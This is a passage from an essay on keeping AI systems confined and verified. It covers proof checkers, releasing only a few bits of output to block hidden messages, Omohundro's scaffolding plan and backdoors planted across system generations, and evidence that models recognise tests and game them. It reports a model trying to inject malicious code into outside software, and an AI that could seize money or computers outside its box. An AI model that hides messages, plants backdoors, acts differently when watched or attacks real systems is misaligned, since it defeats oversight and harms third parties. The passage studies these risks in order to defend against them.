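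Readers also need to check how much of a result the formal statement covers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean accepted a single counterexample to the Poincaré conjecture, whereas the accompanying papers claim infinitely many.

A correct statement may not answer the practical question behind it. The Hirsch conjecture interested people partly because of the simplex method, which solves planning problems by moving from corner to corner of a polytope. The disproof means that the textbook version can't always be fast. However, Huiberts explains that real simplex programs don't follow the textbook version, and that a version which slightly shifts the constraints provably runs in polynomial time. The smallest polytope in the disproof reportedly has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. If a company stopped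 using the simplex method because of this theorem, it would be making a mistake that a proof checker couldn't detect.

If people only want to know whether a conjecture is true, the proof can stay in the box with the confined AI. The supervisor can release just "proved", "disproved" or "neither", which carries at most 1.6 bits. The AI can't get a false statement accepted, so it can only choose between telling the truth and giving no answer. People would learn nothing from the proof itself, but they would also avoid any message hidden in it.

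### Using one system to build the next

Omohundro hoped that limited AIs would help people build less limited ones. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compares this to building a stone arch. An unfinished arch can't support itself, so builders first put up a wooden frame, then remove it when the arch is complete. Early AIs with proven limits would act as the frame.

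In Omohundro's roadmap, people build the first system, S₁, on existing hardware. S₁ helps design hardware that is easier to model accurately, then a successor, S₂, that has fewer constraints but stronger formal guarantees. S₂ helps design S₃, and so on.

The plan is most vulnerable when S₁ hands over its work. S₁ may supply the specification and the model of the new hardware, as well as a design for S₂ and a proof that it is safe. A checker will catch an error in the proof, but not in the specification or the model. The model might leave out a shared cache, as in Omohundro's example of the two virtual machines. If S₂ uses the same model to design S₃, it passes the error on to a system with fewer other limits.

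The limits on S₁ don't prevent this, because the design is the output people asked for. An error in the design could be accidental, or S₁ could have planted it, and either kind could survive from one generation to the next, like the back door in Thompson's compiler.

The risk of an unnoticed error also grows with the number of handovers. If each handover has a 5 percent chance of introducing one, the chance of at least one after ten handovers is 40 percent.

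People can reduce the risk by writing the specification themselves and using the same independently verified checker throughout. Two AIs with different training could each write a model of the hardware, and engineers could compare both with measurements of the real chip. They could also run S₂ inside the box they built for S₁ before removing any limits.

With these precautions, the plan seems reasonable for designing better hardware and writing proofs about it. It is less convincing for another of Omohundro's goals, having the early systems model human values and forms of government. A proof checker cannot verify that a model of human values is right. An AI doing this work would also need a lot of information about people, and Babcock and colleagues warn that such information could help it manipulate them.

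The comparison with an arch is also too optimistic in one respect. Builders usually discover a mistake in an arch at once, because the arch falls when they remove the frame, but a badly specified AI might work well for years before anyone notices the mistake.

### Whether behavior inside predicts behavior outside

Before people relax an AI's limits, they will want to know how it would behave without them. Experiments in confinement are better at showing what an AI can do than at showing this. If it can design a sorting network in confinement, it can design one outside. But an AI that behaves well in confinement may do so because it has recognized a test, or because it has no opportunity to behave badly.

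AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a model considered that it might be under test in 96 percent of cases. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models.

An AI's ability to recognize a test matters less if the AI behaves the same way regardless. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes this ability from the tendency to behave differently because of it. In 43 percent of transcripts, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how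 much.

Researchers with a good container could measure part of this effect. They could run the AI 1,000 times with an obvious sign that it is being tested and 1,000 times without that sign, keeping everything else the same. If it broke a rule in 2 percent of the runs with the sign and 6 percent of those without it, they would know that the sign improved its behavior. But if the AI suspected a test in both sets of runs, they might find no difference and wrongly conclude that suspicion had no effect.

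A model can also behave worse when it suspects that its situation is simulated. In AISI's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

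Bad behavior is usually much stronger evidence than good behavior. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an AI would cause harm if people released it, and that a harmful AI breaks the rules in 5 percent of tests and a harmless one in 0.1 percent. If the AI passes one test, the chance that it is harmful falls only to 48.7 percent. If it fails, the chance rises to 98 percent. Many passes would help if the tests were independent, but an AI that recognizes one test will probably recognize similar ones.

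Even an AI that never suspects it is being tested may behave differently outside confinement, because it will have different opportunities. BoMAI's good behavior in its sealed room, for example, would be weak evidence of how it would behave on an open network, where it could use money or extra computers to raise its reward before the episode ended.

Researchers can make confinement more like the outside world by giving the AI one permission at a time, such as access to a single real database, and watching what it does with it. Each permission makes the test more informative but also gives the AI a real chance to do harm.
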